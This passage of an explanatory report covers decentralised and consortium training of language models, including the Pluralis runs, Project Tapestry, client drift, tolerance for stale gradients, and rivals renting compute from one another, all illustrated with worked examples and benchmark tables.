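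The argument assumes that chips stay the same speed, because a chip twice as fast needs twice the bandwidth. Distance also slows training, since every transfer has to travel to another machine and back. In the Pluralis-8B run, bandwidth above the minimum did not increase the work a contributor did, but the most distant contributors processed about 40% fewer batches than the nearest, partly because they had slower GPUs. Splitting a model into more stages adds more transfers between machines, so the gain from size is greatest if each worker can hold more layers.

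Ryabinin and colleagues also had to keep a pipeline running when machines dropped out. Their system, SWARM, forms temporary pipelines at random and rebalances them after a failure. They used it to train a language model on cheap GPUs that the cloud provider could reclaim at any time, connected at less than 200 megabits a second. The model had a billion weights, which it reused across layers. Without that sharing, it would have had about 13 billion.

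### Sending activations in fewer numbers

Activations are harder to compress than updates because compression errors in one stage's activations enter the next stage's calculation and accumulate through the network. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) avoid these errors in *Subspace Networks*, first called *Protocol Models*, by changing the architecture so that the activations contain less information to begin with.

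In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running list of d numbers for each token. Suppose d is 3 and layers may change only the first two numbers. The third keeps its starting value, which depends on the token and its position, and every worker can look it up in a table. Workers then need to send only the first two, and the next stage can rebuild the full list exactly.

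The real method restricts the layers to k directions, each a mixture of all d numbers, and sends k numbers per token. In Pluralis-8B, k is about 51 and d is 5,120, which cuts the traffic by a factor of about 100 and shortens Snewin's five-second transfer to 0.05 seconds. The method compresses the gradients sent backwards in the same way.

The compression is lossless in that the receiver recovers exactly what the sender had, but the restriction limits what each layer can do. In Pluralis-8B it reduces the trainable weights from about 12 billion to 8.6 billion. Ramasinghe and colleagues expected this to do little harm because the relevant matrices in ordinary models drift towards a few directions during training anyway. They trained a model with 8 billion weights across four regions and found that it learned as well as one trained over data-centre connections. The method also worked on links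 as slow as 80 megabits a second.

All the workers have to adopt the restricted design, which can conflict with other design choices. Pluralis switched to a more stable type of layer that ends by multiplying each of its d output numbers by a separate trainable factor. These factors pushed the output outside the shared directions, so the receiver could no longer rebuild it exactly. Snewin's team solved this by fixing all the factors at the same constant.

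### Joining a run that nobody holds in full

In Node-0, ordinary computers called trainers sent each piece of text through one worker per stage and back, giving more work to faster workers. A newcomer joined one stage and downloaded only that stage's weights and optimizer records, about 2.4 gigabytes per layer, from a worker already there. It could start the download only during the first tenth of an update cycle, to keep the transfer from competing with the exchange of gradients. The newcomer could start work up to five updates behind, but if the download took longer than that, it had to start over.

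Workers used a directory spread over the participating machines to report how many examples they had processed. When a stage's total reached a target, the workers in that stage exchanged gradients and moved to the next update. Each stage had its own counter, so the model as a whole had no single version number. To save a checkpoint, Pluralis collected the weights that all the stages held at the same clock time.

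Exchanges in Node-0 often failed, and some workers averaged with only a tenth of their peers. Replicas of a stage then drifted apart, so every five updates the workers also averaged a sample of their weights directly. Pluralis-8B relied entirely on averaging weights. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage averaged 5% of their weights in the background, covering all the weights in 400 steps.

A newcomer to Pluralis-8B downloaded a checkpoint from cloud storage, where Pluralis saved a new one every 500 steps, but the weights were usually out of date by the time the download finished. The newcomer then received the averages for 400 steps without contributing to them, which was long enough to replace each of its old weights once. Next it trained on real text for 100 steps to bring its optimizer's records up to date, and its work began to affect the averages after that. Contributors joined 669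 times and left 607 times, and Pluralis saw no significant jumps in the loss when newcomers became full participants.

Pluralis also tested how many failures the method could tolerate on the billion-weight model. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed an averaging round, and recovered once the failing workers were gone. In the main run, a worker shut itself down if it failed two rounds out of three.

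### How open the Pluralis runs were

Node-0 checked only that participants were running the official code, which Snewin calls a weak form of verification. Pluralis-8B had stricter entry checks. An admission service tested each machine's hardware and connection, checked its software, and gave it a signed pass that the other machines could verify themselves. Pluralis could exclude a participant by refusing to renew the pass. These measures control who takes part, but unlike Gauntlet, they do not test the quality of each update.

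Anyone could in principle join the run, but it had room for only about 60 outside machines at a time. It received 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses, 208 of which got in at least once. Pluralis ran the beginning and end of the model on its own machines and kept four of its machines in each of the five stages between. Only these machines calculated the averages, so that an unreliable contributor could not disrupt the averaging. Pluralis acknowledges in *Agora* that the run "was not decentralized", although its long-term aim is a protocol without central control.

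Pluralis also hopes that a model split among its contributors can remain their common property. If nobody holds all the weights, nobody can take a full copy of the model, and the contributors could share any income from it. Individual contributors who held one stage of Pluralis-8B did not receive its full weights. But Pluralis had machines on every stage and stored the checkpoints, so it could assemble the whole model.

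### Who chose the architecture and the data

The organisers chose the architecture and training data in all four runs. Prime Intellect used the Llama 3 architecture and tokenizer and trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. Covenant AI also followed the Llama 3 design, but used the tokenizer from Google's Gemma 3 and trained mostly on DCLM, a public collection of web text. Pluralis chose an architecture similar to OLMo for Node-0 and trained both of its models on FineWeb-Edu, a public set of educational web pages.

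Organisers could make some decisions only during the run. Prime Intellect changed the mixture of training texts about 80% of the way through its run. Covenant AI attracted fewer participants than planned, so it held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to give the model time to reach its token target. Later, when the loss stopped improving, Covenant AI reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. Such changes need one party whose instructions everyone follows, even when anybody may contribute.

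### Results beside centrally trained models

The table compares two of the models with centrally trained models that used roughly similar compute. MMLU tests knowledge, HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most sensible continuation of a text, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

| Model | Training | Compute | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0 × 10²² | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
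| LLaMA-7B | Central | 4.2 × 10²² | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | Central | 7.8 × 10²² | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| LLM360 K2 | Central | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Central | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |

Only the upper three models received worked examples before each test, so their scores can't be compared with those of the lower three. INTELLECT-1 falls between the two LLaMA models on knowledge and science but below both on HellaSwag. Covenant-72B is level with the larger centrally trained models on knowledge and slightly behind on HellaSwag. The models were also trained on different texts, so neither comparison isolates the effect of training over the internet. INTELLECT-1 had newer and more carefully filtered data than the LLaMA models of 2023, which should have helped it.

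More weights and more compute do not guarantee a better model. Nous Research, another start-up, trained a 40-billion-weight model called Consilience on its Psyche network, with approved participants and 1.2 trillion tokens. In Covenant AI's tests, the checkpoint from Consilience's first run scored 24.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 on the same test with about a fifth of the compute. The cause of Consilience's poor score is unclear because both the training data and the method differed. Psyche's participants exchange compressed updates at every step instead of training alone for long periods.

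Pluralis judged its models by their training loss. Node-0 reached a loss of 2.75 and stayed close to a centrally trained baseline. Pluralis-8B finished at 2.41. A central run of the same restricted architecture, which Pluralis stopped at 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, had a slightly lower loss at the same points. This comparison is cleaner than the benchmark scores, but because both runs used the restricted architecture, it measures only the harm done by unreliable machines and connections, not any harm from the architecture. For each unit of computing capacity, Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens as a central cluster training a Llama model of similar size.

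### How far these networks are from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the total for the largest models of the time. The compute used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years, or five and a half by Epoch AI's estimate.

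Epoch AI thinks slow connections are a manageable obstacle and gathering enough computing power is a harder one. It compares training networks with two other projects that combined computers from many owners. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 100 days would yield 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network uses equipment worth about $30 billion, enough money to pay for a data centre capable of a frontier run. From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that training runs over the internet could grow another 50 to 5,000 times, and that the current pace of growth could last three to six years. At 20-fold growth a year, however, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

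Larger networks would also waste more of their compute. Epoch AI calculates that going from one DiLoCo worker to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 workers would need about six times the compute of a central run to reach the same quality. Epoch AI concludes that such networks are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

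Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were both completed in 2026. Covenant-72B was already in progress when Epoch AI made its estimate, and its compute falls within the range for existing runs. Pluralis-8B used about 19 times as much compute as Node-0 but half as much as INTELLECT-1. Both are far below the roughly 10²⁵ operations that a run would have needed by the end of 2026 for compute to grow 20 times in a year. Their main advance was letting strangers join and leave during training. Nous Research was still training Consilience in March 2026.

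After INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run that used it to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights, on a network that anyone could join. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing attempts, and machines can do this with weights that are a few updates old. Over 800 machines took part in the run, according to Epoch AI. Prime Intellect trained the successor model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

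The size of these networks also matters for regulation. Many proposals for monitoring AI assume that frontier training happens in a few large data centres, or in several linked by dedicated fibre, which governments can find and inspect. Thousands of scattered machines would be much harder to track. Epoch AI therefore argues that a government watching only large data centres would miss any model small enough to train over the internet. At present that means models trained with about 5 × 10²³ operations. However, an identifiable company designed each of the models in this section and set the terms for joining, so a regulator could contact that company.

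## Project Tapestry, a joint run by separate organisations

In all four internet runs, one organiser chose the architecture and the data. Project Tapestry is an attempt to train a model that many organisations own and govern together. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026 with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as chief science advisor. Members would train one model on data that many of them cannot legally send abroad, and each could then build its own model from the result.

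### What the members agree on

The project's main page, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), describes one base model with many owners. Training repeats a cycle:

1. Every member loads the current weights of the shared base.
2. Each member trains its copy on its own data and its own machines, for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. It sends the change in its weights to a central coordinator and keeps the data.
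4. The coordinator reviews the changes, combines the ones it accepts, and sends out the new base.

This is federated averaging, except that the participants are a few large institutions instead of phones and have a say in how the model develops. The fourth step works much like DiLoCo's outer optimizer. The AI Alliance (2026) calls the arrangement consortium training and acknowledges that the algorithm is not new.

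Between cycles, any member can train the base further on its own language, laws or industry, and it owns the resulting derivative outright. In *Consortium Training*, Wampler (2026) envisions one central node and tens of "sovereign" nodes, which the project abbreviates to N+1. Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic calls the purpose of this design "anti-capture". A member that holds the weights can keep working with them if the consortium later changes its terms.

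The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Workshop Report* (2026) describes four arrangements for members' data that participants discussed at a planning meeting in Paris in May 2026. A member could publish its data, let the consortium train on it but not redistribute it, train on it locally and share only the weight changes, or use it only for its own derivative model.

Information about private data can leak even when the data stays on site. Suppose a network computes y = w × x + b and a site sends the gradient from a single example. The gradient for w is 2x times the error and the gradient for b is 2 times the error, so anyone who receives both can find x by dividing the first by the second. A weight change that accumulates over hundreds of steps mixes many examples, which makes recovering any one of them much harder. The AI Alliance considers the risk lower but not zero. Its article *The Week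 AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline* reports that Dean Wampler, who co-leads the project's architecture, said in New York in June that stopping the shared model from memorising private data was one of the hard parts.

### Who chooses the base model and who governs it

The consortium intends to start from an existing model with public weights and move to one of its own when it has enough computers, data and experience. A working group is responsible for choosing the first model. In mid-2026 the AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group* still listed three open questions: which model to start from, how often members should contribute, and who decides how often.

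The choice matters because the first base fixes the architecture and tokenizer for everyone, including how the tokenizer handles languages its makers had little text for. At the Paris meeting, Hector Liu of the K2 Initiative, a model-building programme at the university MBZUAI, suggested K2's next models as a reference point. They will come in several sizes that share one tokenizer. The working group also wants the consortium to be able to replace the base. Replacing it is difficult for members who have built derivatives, because a derivative is a set of changes to particular weights, and those changes may not work on a different model. A separate group is responsible for moving members' work from one base to the next.

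The project's demonstration code, the AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, puts a coordinator in charge of the base on the consortium's behalf. Before merging a weight change, the coordinator applies a minimum quality standard and an "anti-capture cap", evidently a limit on any one member's influence.

Such a cap conflicts with the usual rule that a site with more data should count for more. Suppose one member trains on 300 billion tokens and another on 100 billion. Weighting by tokens gives the larger member 75% of the weight in the average. A 50% cap gives them equal weight, so each of the smaller member's tokens counts three times as much as each of the larger member's. The members must choose between a model that fits all their data and one that no member dominates, and the working group has not settled how to weight contributions.

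Wampler would borrow other safeguards from open-source software, including a full history of contributions, maintainers who review them, and the ability to reverse any one of them. Reversal is harder with weights than with code. Suppose the base is at 10, member A contributes +1 and member B +3, and the coordinator adds the mean to get 12. If the consortium later rejects A's contribution, the base should have been 13, but all later training has built on 12. To remove A's influence completely, the members would have to repeat that training.

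### Milestone Zero

The AI Alliance finished its first experiments across institutions, which it calls Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. The four sites were BharatGen, India's publicly funded programme for language models; Monash University in Australia; and two others, in Sydney and Virginia. In two trial runs, they trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights, while each site's training data stayed where it was. The plan for the next stage is to go "from two nodes to many", so apparently only two sites merged their weights in any one run.

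The sites compared two merging schedules with the same total amount of training. The AI Alliance reports that halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. DiLoCo lost far less in Google DeepMind's test, even when its workers synchronised 20 times less often. The Tapestry runs may have lost more because they had few merges to begin with, or because the sites' data had less in common than the data in Google's test.

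### What different data does to replicas that train alone

When sites train on different data, each replica moves toward the weights that suit its own data, and the average of the replicas can settle on weights that are not the best fit for the combined data. Researchers call this client drift, after the "clients" of federated learning.

Two sites share the one-weight network y = w × x. Site A has the example x = 1, y = 1, which w = 1 fits perfectly. Site B has x = 2, y = 8, which w = 4 fits perfectly. The mean squared error over both examples is lowest at w = 3.4, where it is 3.6. This is closer to B's ideal weight because B's loss rises four times as steeply as A's when the weight moves away from its ideal value. The sites train from the same weight with a learning rate of 0.05, average their results, and repeat until the average stops changing.

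| Local steps per round | Final shared weight | Loss on both sites' data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 3.60 |
| 5 | 3.08 | 3.86 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 4.46 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 5.61 |

With one step per round, the method is ordinary data parallelism, and the sites find the best weight. With 50 steps, each site almost reaches its own best weight in every round, so the average falls midway between 1 and 4. Further rounds do not help because each one ends at the same average.

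The simplest remedy is to merge more often, which increases traffic. Another is FedProx, which penalises each site for moving far from the weight it started the round with. If the penalty is 4 times the squared distance, sites that train until they stop improving end up at a shared weight of 3.14, instead of 2.5 without the penalty. A penalty of 20 times the squared distance gives a better result, 3.33, but takes more rounds. Each round covers only 11% of the remaining distance, compared with 35% under the weaker penalty.

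SCAFFOLD, another method from federated learning, corrects the direction of each local step. At w = 3.4, site A's gradient is 4.8 and site B's is −4.8. The mean is zero, so the shared weight should not change, but sites that train alone move in opposite directions. Under SCAFFOLD, each site takes its local gradient, subtracts its own gradient from the start of the round and adds the group's mean. At 3.4 this gives 4.8 − 4.8 + 0 = 0 for A and also zero for B, so neither site moves, however many local steps it takes. But each site has to send a correction as large as the model along with its update, and the correction goes out of date if the site misses rounds. The cancellation is also less exact in real training, where gradients come from small random batches and optimizers such as AdamW rescale them.

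Sites can also train partly on the same data. Wampler's outline of consortium training includes shared data sets alongside local ones. If each site in the example did half its training on a shared pool containing both training examples, long local training would end at 3.24.

Recent experiments leave some doubt about whether large models need these corrections. Both DiLoCo and Zhu's single final merge worked well with uneven data. The AI Alliance lists FedProx and SCAFFOLD as techniques for federated learning, but names DiLoCo's outer optimizer for its own cycle. However, the DiLoCo workers' text all came from one collection, and national archives in different languages could differ much more. Halving the merges in Milestone Zero also made the results worse, so drift may not be harmless.

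### When one site is faster than the other

The Indian site had more GPUs and a better network than the Australian one. It finished its data first, and by then it had merged only a couple of updates from Australia.

Suppose two sites each have enough data for 1,000 steps and post an update every 100 steps. If one trains five times as fast, it finishes when the other has posted two updates. The slower site can still use all ten of the faster site's updates, but the faster site's final model includes at most two of the slower site's.

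Google's Decoupled DiLoCo handled slow workers with its quorum and grace window. Missing one worker's update did little harm because all the workers drew on the same body of text. In a consortium, a slow site may be the only source of its language, so the other sites couldn't make up for its missing update. Google could also tell a fast cluster to keep working, whereas BharatGen and Monash would have to agree on it. The consortium could give the slower site a smaller share of the training between merges, or make the faster site wait, which leaves expensive chips idle.

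The sites coped well with broken connections. When one site dropped out, its partner kept training on the last update it had received, and no site waited longer than a set limit for another. This is an advantage of keeping a full replica of the model at every site.

### Cultural tuning changed answers but not behaviour

The members want their own derivatives because they think a model should reflect the values of the people who use it. In Milestone Zero, the project trained a model further on culturally grounded text. This changed how the model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

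A contributor named Jesse submitted a test for measuring such an effect to the project's public code. The test puts World Values Survey questions to three models: the base model, a version trained further on culturally grounded text, and a version trained further on other text in the same language. It uses the answers to place each model on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists use to compare countries' values. The third model is meant to separate the effect of cultural content from the effect of more training on the language.

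A model can learn the expected answers to a survey, which asks for opinions directly, without applying them elsewhere, such as when someone asks for advice on a family quarrel. This is a harder problem for Tapestry than too few merges, which a better schedule can fix. Members who want a derivative with their own values do not yet have a method that works.

### What pooling computers can do for governments

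In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) make a political case for spreading a run over several countries. They consider three obstacles to training frontier models in Europe (electricity, chips and agreement between governments) and find that distributed training eases two of them.

Power companies are more willing to supply several medium-sized sites than one enormous one, and the sites can apply for grid connections in different countries at the same time. A network also benefits more governments than a single giant data centre in one host country would, and it makes it easier to bring in countries outside the EU. The EU already has a body for sharing supercomputers, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking.

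Distributed training does not increase the number of chips available. At the beginning of 2026, Europe had working capacity equal to about 123,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Counting all confirmed and likely projects, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect 3.2 million in Europe by 2030 and at least 19.4 million in the United States. Pooling can still matter, because Europe's clusters are individually too small for a frontier run. But even if Europe pooled all its chips perfectly, it would have had less than a tenth of American capacity in 2026, and would have about a sixth in 2030.

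Their political argument is mainly about where the machines are located. It gives governments a reason to join a shared training run, but those governments would still have to agree on the architecture, the data and how much influence each contributor has. Tapestry's working groups have not yet answered these questions.

### Frontier ambitions and present scale

The AI Alliance wants the shared base and its derivatives to outperform every other model. It argues that people will not use a locally controlled model that is clearly worse than the leading ones, and that the members together have data no single company can get. The second claim is plausible for languages and industries with little text on the public web. But the data might not make up for a shortage of computing power, and Milestone Zero did not test whether it would.

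So far the consortium consists of BharatGen, Monash, Aitomatic, Stony Brook University and Flower Labs, which makes federated learning software. Three more organisations, none known for its computing power, joined for the next stage: OpenMined, which develops privacy tools; the GSMA, the mobile operators' association; and Common Crawl, which maintains a large public archive of web pages. Common Crawl is contributing its experience with web data and under-represented languages (Common Crawl, 2026).

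The roadmap calls for a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026 and larger runs in the first half of 2027. A frontier-scale effort would begin in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, if the consortium has enough chips, data and money by then, and frontier models will have improved in the meantime.

The organisation is also unfinished. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical website describes all eight working groups as provisional, including the one for governance. In September the project was still setting up its initial governance and legal entity. Its data rules were still a version 0.1 list of requirements, which had yet to become a framework for partners to sign.

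Milestone One, scheduled for September to November 2026, was meant to address the problems Milestone Zero had exposed. The first of its three workstreams covers training with many sites and a merging schedule for unequal sites, the second the gap between survey answers and behaviour, and the third the data framework. At the end of November, the AI Alliance's blog listed no report of the results.

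## Why two companies with different models cannot share a training run

Project Tapestry's members agree on one base model before any of them trains, whereas commercial developers each design their own model and start training when they are ready. Suppose two such developers, companies A and B, each own one cluster and want a new language model, and they would like to combine their runs by exchanging updates as DiLoCo workers do.

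### Different architectures

Company A's tokenizer has 128,000 tokens, and its model represents each token by 4,096 numbers. Company B's tokenizer has 200,000 tokens, and its model uses 5,120 numbers for each. The embedding table, which holds one row of weights per token, has 524 million entries in A's model and 1,024 million in B's, so nearly half of B's entries have no counterpart in A's table.

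Cutting B's table down to 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns would make the sizes match, but the rows would still belong to different tokens. The columns wouldn't correspond either, because each model learned to use them differently during training. The matrices in the layers above the table also differ in size, because their dimensions depend on the 4,096 or the 5,120. Exchanging gradients fails too, because a gradient has one entry per weight and so has the same mismatches.

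### The same architecture, different starting weights

Suppose B copies A's design down to the tokenizer, but each company starts from its own random weights. Each weight in A's model then has a counterpart in B's, so the two sets are easy to average, but the result is useless because units in the same position do different jobs in the two networks. B's gradients don't help A either, because they correct B's units, not the ones A has in those positions.

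Before training starts, company B can easily load company A's weights in place of its own, which are still random numbers. After a month of separate training, B would lose a month of work by doing so.

### One company ahead of the other

Suppose B accepts A's architecture and starting weights but begins training 45 days later. The two models then differ only in how far training has got. Any update B sends is stale, because B computed it at weights that A's model had long ago.

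A model with one weight, θ, shows the damage. Let the loss be ½(θ − 10)², so the best weight is 10 and the gradient is θ − 10. Company A's weight has reached 12, where the loss is 2, and it uses a step size of 0.5. Company B's weight is still 0.

- A's own gradient at 12 is 2. A step moves the weight to 12 − 0.5 × 2 = 11, and the loss falls to 0.5.
- B's gradient at 0 is −10. If A applies it, the weight moves to 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 17, and the loss rises to 24.5.

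B's gradient was correct for B, whose weight needs to increase a lot, but A's weight has already moved that far. The reverse also fails, because applying A's gradient moves B's weight from 0 to −1 and raises its loss from 50 to 60.5. Averaging the two weights gives 6, with a loss of 8, which is much better for B but worse for A. B would do better still by copying A's weight, but it would then be training A's model.

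DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 updates. If a run with that many updates took 90 days, a 45-day lead would put B about 117,000 updates behind.

### How much staleness training tolerates

Training can tolerate some delay. In the one-weight example, if every gradient arrives one or two steps late and the step size is 0.5, the weight overshoots and swings back but settles at 10. If every gradient arrives three steps late, the swings keep growing. A smaller step size restores stability. For a delay of k steps, the step size must be below 2 × cos(180° × k/(2k + 1)).

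| Delay in steps | Step size must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.095 |
| 117,000 | 0.000013 |

So staleness can always be traded for slowness in this example, but at B's delay the price is absurd.

The best measurements in language models are of a one-step delay. Pipeline parallelism leaves some chips idle around every update. These chips can start the next batch before the update is ready, but then every gradient is computed from weights that are one version old. Developers have mostly avoided this because they expected it to make training unstable. Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) found in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* that the damage depends mainly on the optimizer. The table gives the final loss of a model with 360 million weights.

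| Optimizer | No delay | One-step delay | One-step delay, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |
| SOAP | 2.581 | 2.608 | 2.590 |
| NAdam | 2.651 | 2.694 | 2.703 |
| AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |

With AdamW, the delayed model ends up slightly worse than a model with 135 million weights trained without delay (2.877). With Muon, a newer optimizer, the delay does almost no harm. Optimizers that rely more on past gradients generally cope better, and Zmushko and colleagues suspect that they do so because they depend less on the latest gradient, which is outdated.

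Their correction uses each late gradient to work out what the previous step should have been. Suppose the program raised a weight by 3 at the last step, and the late gradient gives a rise of 2. The program applies 2 for the current step, then adds 2 − 3 = −1 to correct the last one, for a total of 1. With Muon and this correction, a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion weights reached a loss of 1.906 after training on 200 billion tokens, the same as without delay. With the delay but no correction, the loss was 1.911.

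Uneven delays are harder to compensate for. When Zmushko and colleagues split a model into 16 stages under an older schedule, in which different layers received gradients of different ages, even Muon with the correction lost more than 0.03.

Workers of unequal speed cause long, uneven delays. In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny language model on five workers that took between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds per step, each sending its updates without waiting for the others. The fastest supplied 58% of the updates, which were based on a shared model less than one version out of date on average. Updates from the two slowest were based on models 14 and 16.5 versions out of date. Applying every update without correction gave a final loss of 7.89. HeLoCo compares each block of a late update with the direction in which the shared model has recently been moving, and weakens or turns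 the blocks that point a different way. This lowered the loss to 7.35, compared with 7.41 for a simpler existing correction. A loss of 7.35 means that the model typically gave the right next token a probability of about 1 in 1,500, so none of these models had learned much.

In *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, Shah and Sun (2026) deliberately delayed updates in training runs with eight local steps per round. With DiLoCo's usual outer optimizer, a model with 25 million weights ended at a loss of 8.0 without delay, 85 when updates were four rounds old and 488 when they were sixteen rounds old. Random guessing would give 10.8. Shah and Sun prevent this divergence by shrinking each update according to its age before the optimizer uses it. An update eight rounds old is reduced to 17% of its size and one sixteen rounds old to 2%, and the program discards anything 32 rounds old. With this method, a model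 with a billion weights trained stably, but its loss also stayed near that of random guessing. The runs were very short, and Shah and Sun work for a company that builds decentralised AI, so the evidence is stronger for the divergence than for the remedy. They also note that delays in Decoupled DiLoCo are much shorter in practice. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes its design as never having to apply a gradient computed on an earlier version of the weights.

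Reinforcement learning tolerates old weights better, since most machines send in attempts at problems rather than gradients. In *DORA* (2026), a system that caps the delay at three versions, attempts made with the current weights succeeded 58.9% of the time, against 55.6% for attempts one version old. The gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to finish after the weights have changed. The test measured the quality of the attempts, not of the model trained on them. *GAC* (2026) reports that a common training method did substantially worse on seven reasoning tests when the attempts were 16 versions old, and collapsed when they were 32 versions old. Adjusting the gradients kept training stable even at 32 versions.

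Training can therefore tolerate a lag of one version to a few dozen, depending on the method. Even if A and B exchanged updates only every 100 steps, a 45-day lead would be more than 1,000 versions, and Shah and Sun's rule would discard everything B sent.

### Taking turns on the hardware

The obvious conclusion is that companies on different timelines have nothing to pool. That holds for updates, but the clusters themselves are another matter.

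Suppose each model takes 90 days to train on one cluster, or 45 days on two if doubling the hardware doubles the speed. Company A starts training on day 0, and company B is ready to start on day 45. If each uses only its own cluster, A finishes on day 90 and B on day 135.

The companies could instead take turns. On day 45, A has 45 cluster-days of training left. B postpones its own run and lends A its cluster, so A finishes 22.5 days later. Both clusters then train B's model in 45 days.

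| | A finishes | B finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Each on its own cluster | Day 90 | Day 135 |
| Both clusters on A's model, then on B's | Day 67.5 | Day 112.5 |

The two companies pool their hardware for one model at a time, so both get their models 22.5 days sooner without having to agree on an architecture, a tokenizer or a set of weights.

The exchange is less even than the table suggests. B lends 22.5 cluster-days and gets 45 back, which keeps A's cluster busy until day 112.5 instead of day 90. If A has another model waiting and returns only the 22.5 cluster-days it borrowed, B finishes on day 135, as it would have alone. B gains only because A lends more than it borrowed, and A may well want payment for the difference.

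B also has to lend its cluster first. If A leaves once its model is finished on day 67.5, B has only its own cluster and finishes on day 157.5. And each company's weights spend weeks on machines its competitor controls.

The comparison also depends on an assumption about speed. A gains as long as two clusters are faster than one, but B gains only if two clusters do more than 1.5 times the work of one. In theory that is easy. In Epoch AI's plan for 23 sites joined by dedicated fibre, exchanging gradients adds at most 5% to the training time, and B would still finish on day 116 with that delay. In practice, even a single owner can fail to connect its sites efficiently. SpaceX, whose xAI unit develops the Grok models, ran into delays on the links and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin,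 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Two companies that bought their chips separately should expect at least as much trouble.

### Developers that rent from their rivals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the same month. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis notes in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Release dates don't show when training began, and a company may hold back a finished model. But three releases in one month make it unlikely that different schedules are the main thing stopping these companies from sharing a training run. They also suggest that a leading developer nearly always has another model to train, so it rarely has an idle cluster to lend.

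It may have one to sell, though. After its trouble with Colossus 1, SpaceX rented the whole site to Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), gives a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus II. After further deals, Anthropic had by October arranged for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX computing through 2029, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Google, which makes its own AI chips, agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 GPUs, according to *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

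SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting out AI compute, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that Anthropic could ask for another 10 gigawatts, over thirty times the capacity of Colossus 1, according to *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

Renting solves most of the problems with taking turns. One company pays the other, so neither has to lend its cluster first and trust the other to return the favour, and the renter's model can be as different from the owner's as necessary. These deals do not prove that a rival's cluster can handle a frontier training run, however. Anthropic linked the first deal to higher usage limits for Claude's customers, and answering customers' requests is work that divides easily among separate machines.

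Anthropic still depends on SpaceX, a competitor. Their first agreement let either side leave with 90 days' notice, just long enough to finish the run in the example if it had already started. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Musk wrote that SpaceX had requested the short term. Under the later terms, which cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, neither side can give notice before January 2027. *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (Begeek, 2026) reports that Musk also made the unusual promise in July not to sabotage Anthropic.

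Anthropic's prospectus describes the problem with its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors, investors and customers. They could "prioritize their own compute needs", and what they learn about Anthropic's business "could inform their competitive strategies". Forlini reports that Anthropic has responded with a plan to lease its own data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years, and with software that moves work between four makers' chips so that it depends less on any one supplier. That software took years to build, which suggests it would be hard for A and B to swap clusters at short notice.

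### The case for a joint run

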